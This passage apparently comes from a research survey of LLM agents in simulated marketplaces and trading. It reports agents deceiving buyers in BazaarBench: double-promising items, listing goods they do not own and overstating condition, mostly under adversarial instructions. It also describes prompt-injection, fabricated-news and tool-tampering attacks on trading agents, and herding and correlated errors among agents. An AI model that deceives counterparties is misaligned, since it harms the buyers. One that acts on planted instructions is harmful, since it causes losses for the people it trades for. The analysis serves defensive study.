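The simulator stores the true ownership and condition of every item separately from what sellers say about it, so a program can check most claims about goods. The judge, GPT-5, reads the relevant messages and transaction records. It also reads the agents' recorded reasoning to see whether they considered a failure beforehand. Wang and colleagues track each failure through five stages, from consideration to completion, and count it once, at the furthest stage the evidence supports.

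Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 188 of 200 sampled cases. However, the judge's input named the model and the instructions, which may have biased it toward finding more wrongdoing in the adversarial runs. The main results on missing and overstated goods come from the records, so they do not have this weakness.

### What the BazaarBench agents did

Under ordinary instructions, all five models promised the same item to more than one buyer. In one case, a GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to one buyer for $27 and offered it to another as a backup. The seller described the double sale as "problematic" in its recorded reasoning but confirmed both deals. The platform's design contributed to such failures. It did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Sellers could see their existing deals, but no field marked the item as promised.

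Deadlines raised attempted double promises from 71 to 107, but they also raised the number of deals. Attempts per hundred deals with a tested seller rose from about 7.8 to 9.9, a smaller proportional increase than in the raw counts.

Adversarial instructions had a much larger effect on some models. The table shows what share of the tested sellers' agreed deals the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

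| Sellers' model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini have similar figures for different reasons. When told to cheat, GPT-5.5 tried five times to list goods it did not own or to overstate their condition, compared with 746 times for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini made 24 such attempts under each set of instructions, so it seems to have been careless in both cases. With only one run for each combination of model, market and instructions, small differences cannot be interpreted, but the increase for GPT-5.4 is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

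The high completion rates are weak evidence of the buyers' vigilance because the simulation did not give buyers a fair chance to detect deception. A buyer who met the seller could inspect the item, but the inspection returned a quality value stored with the listing, not the item's true condition. The researchers later identified 1,422 completed deals that a buyer should have refused after a proper inspection. In 1,407 of them, the inspection had agreed with the advertisement.

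The researchers also recalculated earnings as if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had then refused the bad deals. Adversarial instructions had originally raised average earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week. In the recalculation, they raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. But the sellers had no chance to respond to the better inspections. Buyers could not inspect shipped goods before confirmation, and all the bad deals that survived the recalculation were shipments, so a seller that learned from its results would probably stop agreeing to meet and ship instead.

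BazaarBench is the most current of these studies because it includes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which date from March and April 2026. GPT-OSS-120B is from 2025.

### Ratings and deposits

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared two institutions meant to keep sellers honest. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the market five times. All the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

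A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Sellers could advertise either kind as high quality, and buyers learned the actual quality only after paying. An honest high-quality sale therefore earned the seller $4, but selling a low-quality product as high quality earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

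In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers who claimed high quality could also back the claim with a warranty and an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who cheats under warranty earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p exceeds one quarter.

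| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' utility | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality goods sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |

Deception fell from about 13% to 3% of sales. When sellers could offer a warranty, they made more high-quality products, which create more value, so both sides gained.

However, the experiment didn't test the ratings fairly. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on sale, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. In such a market, a seller interested only in profit would cheat on every sale in both versions, leaving off the warranty in the second. The GPT-4o sellers were far more honest than that in both. The drop from 13% to 3% is therefore not simply a response to the deposit's effect on profits. It may be partly due to how the rules were described,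 and a seller more focused on profit might not respond in the same way.

In the stress tests, sellers received messages about higher platform fees, debt or a price war through a channel that also let them talk to each other. With ratings only, deceptive sales averaged between 7 and 10 per run, compared with 45.8 without the channel. Because the pressure and the chance to talk were introduced together, this comparison can't separate their effects. With the warranty, deceptive sales fell to zero under fee pressure and one under debt, but only to eight in the price war, from 9.8 with ratings alone.

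### Adversaries that do not learn

Tests with scripted adversaries probably understate the threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted five prepared texts, but a malicious seller could try hundreds, track its sales and keep whatever worked. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 300 variations would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The seller could then reuse a successful text on every customer whose agent runs on the same model. The adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo also relied on many attempts.

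The LLM sellers in BazaarBench were less rigid. One listed a $150 vacuum cleaner it didn't own and asked the buyer seven times for a phone number and six times for payment in advance. But their instructions stayed the same for the whole week, and nobody trained them on the results. The outcome also depends on how readily the sellers cheat. A purchasing agent that meets only GPT-5.5 sellers will encounter few false listings even when those sellers are told to cheat, so its clean record may reflect GPT-5.5's behavior more than its own.

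A more demanding test would keep the purchasing agent fixed, let the seller revise its approach after each batch of sales, and report losses against the number of attempts. An agent that loses nothing in 10 attempts but half its budget after 1,000 needs both a better model and a limit on how often strangers can approach it.

### Missing refunds, identity checks and liability

The opposite objection is that simulated sellers face too few penalties for cheating. A real platform may refund the buyer, withhold the seller's payment or close the account, and a court may impose heavier penalties. BazaarBench has no refunds or disputes, and Wang and colleagues say their results are not estimates of fraud on a live platform. The recalculation with proper inspections supports this objection, since one safeguard removed nearly all the extra profit from cheating.

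Refunds alone are a weak deterrent, though. A seller who lists a nonexistent vacuum cleaner has spent nothing on it. If the buyer gets the $150 back with probability r, the seller still expects to make 150 × (1 − r) dollars, which is never a loss. Deterrence needs a penalty on top of the refund, such as a forfeited deposit or a ban, and a ban only hurts a seller who can't return under another name. When Lei and colleagues questioned their sellers before the sellers acted, 63% of the answers showed an intention to shed a bad reputation by taking a new identity. Identity checks may therefore matter more than refunds, and a simulation could test this by changing one safeguard at a time.

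These safeguards also do little about some of the failures in these studies. A customer whose agent accepted the first offer has nothing to dispute, because she got what the agent ordered at the agreed price. Nor does a customer whose agent was steered by planted text to a real restaurant that charged slightly more than the one next door. In both cases, she would have to know about the better offer to complain, and she was relying on the agent to find it.

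## Manipulated information and hostile conditions in trading

A shopper's agent usually knows which seller sent it a misleading message, so a platform can punish that seller with a bad rating, a lost deposit or a ban. Such penalties are harder to apply on an exchange, where a trading agent rarely knows who is on the other side of its trade and an adversary may never trade with it. Someone who wants a share to fall can publish a false story for every trader to read. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes*.

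Ratings and deposits do little against an anonymous poster. But a public lie is easier to correct than a private one, because if it lowers a price, anyone who knows it is false can profit by buying, which pushes the price back up.

The damage an adversary can do depends largely on what it can alter.

| What the adversary alters | Access it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | An account on a website or social network | False news, one-sided posts |
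| Market data | Control of a data feed, or enough money to move prices | Altered prices, misleading orders |
| The agent's own tools and records | A way into the operator's systems | A false list of holdings, rewritten instructions |

### Public information

*Fake News, Real Crashes* tested whether an attacker who could only post in public could manipulate a single agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, that traded 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for planted text telling it to ignore its instructions. Fabricated news worked more often because the agent's job is to act on news. For some stories, removing surface marks of credibility cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the false claim stayed the same.

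The attack's success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake set of technical indicators changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions. A tester who always starts the agent from the same position could therefore badly misjudge how vulnerable it is.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a team of agents instead. Analysts report on news, social media and prices, two researchers argue for and against buying, a trader makes a proposal, and a risk manager takes the final decision. The team ran on GPT-4.1 and made one decision a day on Bitcoin and four large US technology stocks, over 61 trading days in early 2026. The success rate was

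(days on which the attack changed the decision to the attacker's target) ÷ (days on which the decision would otherwise have been something else).

When fabricated stories replaced one news article in ten, the attack succeeded on 21.8% of these days when the aim was to make the agent sell and on 19.1% when the aim was to make it buy. Instructions hidden in one social media post in ten succeeded more often, at 29.8% and 24.0% respectively. Raising the share of fabricated articles from 10% to 80% increased the success rate for buying only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

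*Fake News, Real Crashes* counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares at all, while Na and colleagues counted only a switch to the attacker's chosen action. Their figures therefore don't show that the team was three times as robust as the single agent.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced false social media posts through a team of GPT-4o-mini agents that traded Apple shares in a replay of November 2021. Three analysts covered social media, news and company financials, and a coordinator combined their reports. The false posts made up 15% to 75% of the posts that the social media analyst read. In one version of the attack they were randomly positive or negative, and in the other they were always negative.

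The researchers measured how far the error spread by subtracting each agent's forecast in a clean run from its forecast under attack. At the lowest dose of negative posts, the analyst's forecast shifted by −0.78 and the coordinator's by −0.41. At the highest dose, the shifts were −1.41 and −0.59. The other two analysts therefore diluted the error by about half, but the rest still reached the decision.

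The posts with random directions had little effect on the team. Returns for the month were 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points higher with them than without, presumably by luck. That difference is a rough guide to the noise in the experiment, so a loss of a point or two in the other conditions deserves little weight.

### Market data

Research on altered market data is older than LLM trading agents. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an attacker who controls an algorithmic trader's data stream and can steer the trader's predictions with changes too small to notice, even without knowing which prediction model the trader uses. In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) showed in a simulated order book that an attacker can also deliver misleading data by trading, and that this can harm some other participants. As in spoofing, the attacker needs no access to anyone's feed, because its orders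 become part of the data that others use.

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on recorded cryptocurrency prices in four conditions. The first left the prices unaltered. The second added random price noise of 2% and bursts of trading volume. The third added false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range, and the fourth added false signals aimed at common trading rules. Scores out of 100 combined return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades and drawdown.

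| Model | Unaltered | Random noise | False breakouts | Targeted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Grok 4.1 Fast and six other models scored between 32 and 34.3 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held, which they call robustness through inaction. Testers can't tell this from skill by the score alone, so they should also report the number of trades, or the number of purchases when testing purchasing agents.

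The targeted signals did surprisingly little harm, and seven of the 12 models scored higher with them than with unaltered prices. The signals were aimed at rules based on moving averages and similar indicators, so they do not harm an agent that does not follow such rules. Gemma3-27B's largest drop, 28 points, came from random noise. With one run per model and only six trading tasks, even that drop could partly be chance. The benchmark provides better evidence that many models trade passively than that any of them can withstand manipulation.

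### The agent's own tools and records

An attacker with access to the operator's systems can do far more. Na and colleagues cite a March 2025 case in which a hacker reportedly got into the dashboard of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot, and the bot lost about $100,000 in ether.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) divided a trading agent into four components: market intelligence, strategy, records of its holdings, and execution. They attacked the first three in a replay of October 2025, in which the agent had $5,000 to invest in about 100 NASDAQ stocks. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" one analysed, decided and traded in that order. The table shows both agents' returns for the month.

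| Attack | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81% | 0.91% and 0.99% in two runs |
| None, with real news added | 11.59% | Not reported |
| Fake news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Reversed instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| False entries in the trading history | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The false report of holdings had opposite effects on the two agents. The adaptive agent kept reading that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose, and the agent earned more than it would have without the attack. The procedural agent kept reading that it still owned shares it had already sold, so it kept selling. This built up a short position, a bet on falling prices, in a rising market. Its average exposure was more than six times the value of its portfolio, and with no outside limits on its trading, it lost 61%. A broker that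 enforced an ordinary borrowing limit would probably have blocked most of these sell orders.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the adaptive agent's price and news tools with a hostile imitation. The agent bought during a fake crash and sold everything during a fake recovery. The next day it recorded nine Apple shares it no longer owned. A program that compares the agent's records with the broker's before each trade would catch both this error and the false reports of holdings.

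The results are weak evidence that the procedural agent is safer against false information than the adaptive agent. The procedural agent kept only about a fifth of its money in the market, compared with three quarters for the adaptive agent, so its mistakes cost less. Its 5.83% return under fake news is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues give no result for the same agent with real news. They call the return close to that of a clean run, but the clean runs earned about 1%.

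Leaving out fees also understates the damage. Reversed instructions raised the adaptive agent's number of trades from 47 to 391. At a hypothetical $1 a trade, the fees alone would have taken 7.8% of its starting capital.

Na and colleagues found that the effect of a compromised agent depended heavily on its role in the trading team they tested. When they told one researcher to argue for the attacker's side, the attack succeeded on 41.9% of days for selling and 53.3% for buying. Reversing a trader's objective succeeded much less often, on 18.0% of days for selling and 13.8% for buying, perhaps because the risk manager corrected the trader. Placing a false order from a superior in the risk manager's input succeeded on 95.5% of days for selling and 98.9% for buying. The risk manager both checked and made the team's decision, so no other agent could correct its mistake. Limits in an ordinary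 program outside the language models would provide an independent check.

An attack could change a decision without losing much money. In a $100,000 portfolio, one day's attack on the risk manager lowered the final value by $43 on average, and the typical successful attack did not change it at all. The simulated portfolio was always either fully invested or fully in cash, so a buy order had no effect if it already held the asset, and a sell order had none if it didn't. The reversed objective raised the final value by $40 on average. Ranking attacks by how many decisions they change will therefore give a different order from ranking them by losses.

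### Whether a team dampens or spreads an error

Adding agents to a team usually reduced the damage in these studies. Sua and colleagues made the clearest comparison by giving the same negative posts to a single agent and to four kinds of team. The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points.

| Decision structure | 15% false posts | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
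| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two general coordinators | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Three analysts, one optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three analysts, three overlapping coordinators | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The single agent did worst at every dose. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, the three teams with several coordinators again lost much less than the single agent. The team with one coordinator lost less only at low doses, and at 75% it lost 6.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the single agent. The differences among the three teams with several coordinators are too small to rank them, given how much random posts changed the results. All the runs covered one stock in one month when its price rose, so an agent that turned pessimistic was bound to lose out. In a falling month, the same false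 posts could have saved it money.

Na and colleagues also found that teams resisted attacks better than a single agent. Attacks aimed at buying succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and between 29.1% and 48.1% of the time against four kinds of team. But these averages include an attack that rewrites one agent's objective. That attack corrupts a third of the advice in a team of three analysts but the whole decision in a single-agent system, so part of the teams' advantage comes from how the researchers defined the attack.

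How the team reaches its decision can matter as much as its size. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a hierarchy in which separate agents reported to a central trader cut the attack's success rate to 9%, while a debate among equals left it at 74%. The false story still appeared in some agents' reports in both designs, but the central trader usually did not act on it. Na and colleagues compared four ways of combining three analysts' reports. With GPT-4.1, their results depended on both the method and the direction of the attack.

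| How the team decides | False news, target sell | False news, target buy | Hidden instructions, target sell | Hidden instructions, target buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading one another's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 4.1% | 28.1% |
| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 10.5% | 44.8% |
| One agent weighs all reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 33.2% |

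Majority voting among the three analysts was the best defence against attacks aimed at selling, but the worst against attacks aimed at buying. The uncorrupted analysts rarely voted to sell, so one corrupted vote almost never made a majority. But on 44.6% of the relevant days, at least one uncorrupted analyst favoured buying, so a single corrupted vote was enough. When the attacker corrupted two of the three analysts' sources, both kinds of attack aimed at buying succeeded 68.7% of the time.

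A short calculation shows when voting helps against a story that reaches all three voters. Suppose it fools each of them independently with probability p. It then wins the vote with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If the story fools each of the three voters independently 20% of the time, it fools a majority only 10.4% of the time. If it fools each voter 60% of the time, it fools a majority 64.8% of the time, and a single agent would be slightly safer. Voting therefore helps only if the story would fool each voter less than half the time. Three copies of one model that read the same headline will also tend to make the same mistake, which removes most of the benefit.

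Letting agents check one another's work can also spread errors. With a Qwen model, false news meant to prompt selling succeeded 29.0% of the time when analyst agents revised their reports after reading one another's, compared with 16.7% when one agent weighed all the reports and 4.1% under majority voting. The revisions seem to have repeated the false story instead of weakening it. Deployers can't safely choose a team structure based on results from another model, so they should test the team they intend to use, with attacks that push it to buy as well as attacks that push it to sell.

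Without an attack, the voting team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points, the most of any team. False news wiped out almost all of that lead. However, the unattacked team had started in cash and voted to hold 293 out of 305 times, so its lead probably came from staying out of falling markets. If so, the attack mostly removed the benefit of not trading.

### Recorded prices and missing opponents

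The five studies of LLM agents described above all use recorded prices or altered versions of them. As in any backtest, the attacked agent never moves the market and no other trader reacts. These experiments therefore test an agent against hostile input, which is misleading content the tester prepared in advance. They do not test it against a hostile player, which would choose its actions for gain, bear their costs and be able to change its approach when they failed.

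The measured loss depends strongly on whether prices can react to the false story. Suppose an agent owns 100 shares at £100, sells them because of a false story and buys them back the next day, when everyone knows the truth. In a replay where the recorded price is £100 on both days, the agent loses nothing, although the story fooled it. In a real market, other readers may sell first and push the price down to £95. The agent then receives £9,500 and, once the price has recovered, can buy back only 95 shares. It has lost 5%, and whoever bought its shares at £95 has gained.

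In a replay, the loss instead depends on how the recorded price happened to move afterwards. This helps explain how an agent with false records could earn more than one with accurate records. Replays can also exaggerate the damage. In the experiment with Apple shares, the negative posts continued for a month, and neither the company nor any other investor contradicted them.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning agent that traded and posted on social media in a simulated exchange, where traders' orders affected prices. About every 30 seconds, the agent decided how many shares to trade and how positive or negative a post should be, and a small language model wrote the post. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of their prevailing mood. The agent was rewarded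 only for the change in its portfolio's value, yet it learned to increase its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts.

Testing only for agents with malicious instructions would miss this. But Byrd's experiment omits some of the strategic interaction in a market, because the trader that read the posts followed a fixed rule and could not learn to ignore a source that had misled it. Most of the other orders also came from historical records.

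A tester can add the missing reactions in stages and give the agent the same false story each time:

1. With recorded prices, the test shows whether the story changes the agent's decision.
2. If the agent's own orders move the price, the test also shows what it costs the agent to act on the story.
3. If other traders respond, some by selling and others by buying after the fall, the test shows how far the price moves and how quickly it recovers.
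4. If the attacker has to trade for its profit and can revise its stories, and the other traders can learn to distrust them, the test shows whether the attack still pays after everyone has adapted.

An attack that succeeds at the first stage may fail at the last because it earns too little. Suppose a false story moves the price by d, and the attacker trades Q shares before the move and reverses the trade afterwards. If each of the two trades costs ηQ per share, where η is larger in a less liquid market, the attacker's profit is

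Q(d − 2ηQ).

The attacker's profit is greatest when Q = d/(4η), where it equals d²/(8η). A safeguard that halves the price movement therefore cuts the maximum profit by three quarters. If publishing the story and avoiding detection would cost more than the remaining profit, a rational attacker will not try. A replay can't show whether a safeguard reduces the profit that far.

A defence can also look worse when opponents respond to it. An attacker who faces a majority vote has a reason to corrupt two sources instead of one, and an attacker who sees that traders ignore unknown accounts may spend months building a trusted one. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes AutoRedTrader, a program that revises false stories based on the victim's reactions and succeeded in 26.67% of its attacks on Bitcoin data. A full market test would also have to let the victim and the other traders adapt to the attacker.

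## Information cascades and correlated errors

Many agents can make the same mistake without anyone deceiving them. Suppose 300 agents sell the same stock within an hour, and selling turns out to be wrong. They may have formed an information cascade, in which each agent set aside its own evidence because the earlier sellers seemed to have information it lacked. They may instead have made correlated errors, each reaching the same wrong conclusion separately because they share a model, a prompt or a source. Or each may have sold because it expected the others' selling to cost it money, as in a run on a fund, without learning anything from them about the stock's value.

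People often call all three "herding", and they may look the same on a price chart. The difference matters because hiding the agents' trades from one another can prevent a cascade but does nothing about a flaw in a model they all use.

### How a cascade forms

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of a cascade in 1992. In a version with purchasing agents, a new kettle is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agent should buy it if it is more likely good than bad. Each agent has a private signal, such as the result of its own research, which is right 70% of the time. The agents decide in turn. Each sees whether earlier agents bought the kettle, but not their signals, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

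1. The first agent follows its signal, so its decision reveals the signal to everyone.
2. Suppose the first agent bought. The second also buys if its signal is favourable. If its signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If both bought, the third agent buys whatever its own signal. The second agent would buy with probability 0.85 if the kettle were good (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it were bad. The two purchases therefore make the odds that the kettle is good (0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65), or about 3.05 to 1. An unfavourable signal lowers them to 1.31 to 1, which still favours buying.
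4. The third purchase reveals nothing about the third agent's signal, so the fourth agent faces the same odds and also buys, as does everyone after it.

The same steps lead to a cascade of refusals if the first two agents decline. If they make different decisions, their signals must have differed too, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

When the kettle is good, the first two agents both buy with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and both decline with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process restarts. The probability of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore

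0.195 / (1 − 0.21) = 24.7%.

An agent that relied only on its own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others helps a little. But a cascade leaves nearly all of the 101 agents' signals unused. If the agents decided independently, their majority would be wrong only about 0.0013% of the time.

The result depends on what agents do when the evidence is balanced. If they followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the second agent's decision would always reveal its signal, and the wrong cascade would occur only 15.5% of the time.

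Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand purchases contain hardly more evidence than the first two. Suppose someone publishes an unfavourable test of the kettle that is right 70% of the time, which is no better than a single agent's signal. The odds fall from 3.05 to 1.31, so an agent whose own signal is also unfavourable now declines, and agents are again using their own information.

### When the price responds to each trade

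Unlike the kettle's price, a share's price rises as people buy it. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that this can remove the cascade. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) uses Avery and Zemsky's model with a share worth either 0 or 100. A market maker sets the price to the share's expected value given the trades so far. Each trader again has a signal that is right 70% of the time.

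After two purchases the price is 84.5. A third trader with a favourable signal now values the share at 92.7 and buys, but one with an unfavourable signal values it at 70 and sells. The price already includes what the first two purchases revealed, so copying them earns nothing. More generally, if the price implies a probability q that the share is worth 100, a favourable signal raises that probability to

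0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)),

which is always above q, while an unfavourable signal always lowers it below q. Each trader therefore does best by following its own signal, and each trade adds information to the price.

Herding returns if the market maker underestimates how much the trades reveal. In the second version of the model, there is a 15% chance that an event has changed the share's value. If there was no event, the value stays at 50 and all trading is random. If there was one, 95% of traders have a signal and know that the event happened. The market maker doesn't know this, so it puts the chance that an order came from an informed trader at only about 14%. The table shows results for the first two purchases, calculated with Hansen and Lee's formulas.

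| | After one purchase | After two purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| Value to a trader with a favourable signal | 84.1 | 92.3 |
| Value to a trader with an unfavourable signal | 49.2 | 68.6 |

After one purchase, an informed trader with an unfavourable signal still sells. After two purchases, the share looks cheap to informed traders whatever their signal, so they all buy. This herding is temporary because each trade moves the price, and eventually traders act on their private signals again.

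Buyers in an ordinary shop have no such protection. If the price of the kettle stays the same after the first purchases, later buyers pay nothing extra to copy them. A seller that raised its prices with demand might weaken the cascade, but it would have no reason to choose exactly the price that offsets the information in earlier orders.

Customer ratings are a partial substitute. A buyer who has used the kettle knows more than one who has only ordered it, so honest ratings can end a cascade of purchases of a bad product, but not a cascade of refusals, because a product that nobody buys gets no ratings. A dishonest seller could also start a cascade. In the model, two fake purchases are enough if later agents believe they are real, and in Magentic Marketplace, false claims of popularity diverted payments by some of the weaker models.

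### Financial professionals and language models

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions of the market on people in an experiment published in 2009. They recruited 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, divided them into four groups of eight, and had each group trade for eight rounds in each version. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with 32 agents on each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The agents had to give a decision for both a favourable and an unfavourable signal, so the researchers could see directly whether the signal changed the decision. The table shows shares of all decisions, averaged over the four models.

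| Decision | People, certain event | Models, certain event | People, uncertain event | Models, uncertain event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Trade with the majority whatever the signal (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
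| Make the same trade whatever the signal, with no majority | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models never herded, and the professionals rarely did. When the event was uncertain, herding would have been the most profitable choice in about 40% of the professionals' decisions, and they took that opportunity in about 4%. These figures are estimates because Hansen and Lee had to use simulation to reconstruct how often people's trades went with the majority.

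The models avoided herding mainly because they failed to learn from earlier trades. In one round, the price was 62 after four of the six previous traders had bought, one had sold and one had stayed out. Claude 3.7 calculated that the share was worth 70 with a favourable signal and 30 with an unfavourable one, as if nobody had traded before it. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases.

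The same mistake explains why models sometimes traded against the majority. At a price of 15.52, an agent with an unfavourable signal bought because it valued the share at 30. The share was worth about 7 by the model's formula, because the low price already reflected other traders' bad news.

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders may make markets less prone to herding. That seems right for agents that reason like these four models, but their reluctance to herd lowered their payoffs. After the researchers told the agents when herding was profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit would have a strong reason to remove that reluctance.

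Hansen and Lee then simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trades each, using the decision patterns from the experiment. With the profit-guided agents, the price ended within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of the markets. In the worst market, it was off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible, because a cascade had started from wrong signals. A tester who looked only at the median would have concluded that these agents made the market more accurate.

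With a fixed price, as in the kettle example, the models followed their own signals in 99.7% of decisions, although copying would have been best in 38%. So these models probably would not have started a cascade among shoppers. But they date from 2024 and early 2025, and they seem to have avoided copying only because of one shortcut in their reasoning, which newer models may not take.

### The same mistake made separately

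One variation of Hansen and Lee's experiment produced a correlated error. When the researchers replaced the original white and blue signals with green for favourable and red for unfavourable, the models traded as before. When they made red favourable and green unfavourable, and explained the new meaning, Claude 3.5 traded against the signal in every decision. If every agent in a market had run on that model, all of them would have traded in the wrong direction without copying one another. Claude 3.7 handled the reversal about as well as the original colours.

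Testing one agent for accuracy can't show how many others will fail at the same time. Suppose again that each of 101 agents is right 70% of the time, but that a flaw they all share makes them all wrong in 10% of cases. In the other cases they decide independently, and each is right 78% of the time. Each agent still scores 70% in its own test, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.0013%.

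A shared prompt can have a similar effect. According to Wang and Saxena, Apte's *Do LLM trading agents herd?*, a market stress test presented in 2026, found that shared prompts concentrate the actions of LLM traders. Identical instructions can produce identical orders from agents that never interact, so this concentration alone is not evidence that traders copy one another.

Ross and colleagues tested the effect of a shared source. In their simulated market, the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and LLM agents traded on a noisy estimate of it. Without misleading commentary, the price followed the true value more closely as LLMs replaced random traders. The agents' similarity helped because they all corrected the price in the same direction.

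In another version, every agent read eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value was 120, an agent that believed the comments would have estimated the value at about 92 to 96 and sold at a price of 100, when it should have bought. In a market of only LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

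| Model | Orders in the right direction, neutral comments | Orders in the right direction, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

The comparison with neutral comments is good evidence that the misleading ones caused the error. It does not show how often false commentary would cause such a large error in practice. The comments were unanimous, repeated every round and included an instruction, so the test partly measured whether the agents would obey planted text. When every trader was an LLM, the market also had no independent investors who knew the true value and could profit by buying.

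### Finding the cause

A tester can separate a cascade from a correlated error by changing one feature of the simulation at a time.

| Change | In a cascade | In a correlated error |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the other agents' actions | Agents disagree as often as their private signals do | Agents still agree |
| Reorder the moves | The crowd may settle on the opposite choice | The choice stays the same |
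| Reverse one agent's private signal | An early agent changes its choice, a late one does not | The effect is the same early or late |
| Swap the model | The cascade remains if the new model also learns from others | The error disappears if the model caused it, but not if a shared source did |

For example, suppose seven of ten agents have a favourable signal about the kettle. If two of these seven decide first, all ten buy, but if two of the other three decide first, nobody buys. The total evidence is the same in both cases, so only the order can explain the difference.

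To identify a rush driven by payoffs, the tester can make each agent's payoff independent of how many others act. A run on a fund should then stop, whereas a cascade or a correlated error would continue. Hiding the other agents' actions is a less reliable test for a run, since investors may withdraw merely because they expect others to.

Hiding individual trades is also not enough if the agents can still see a price that those trades have moved. The tester has to hide the price too, or supply one that does not respond to the agents. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which the order book lacked offers on at least one side in about 34% of events when imitation was strongest. To check that imitation was the cause, the study took a different approach and used a control with a push of matching size that did not respond to what the traders were doing.

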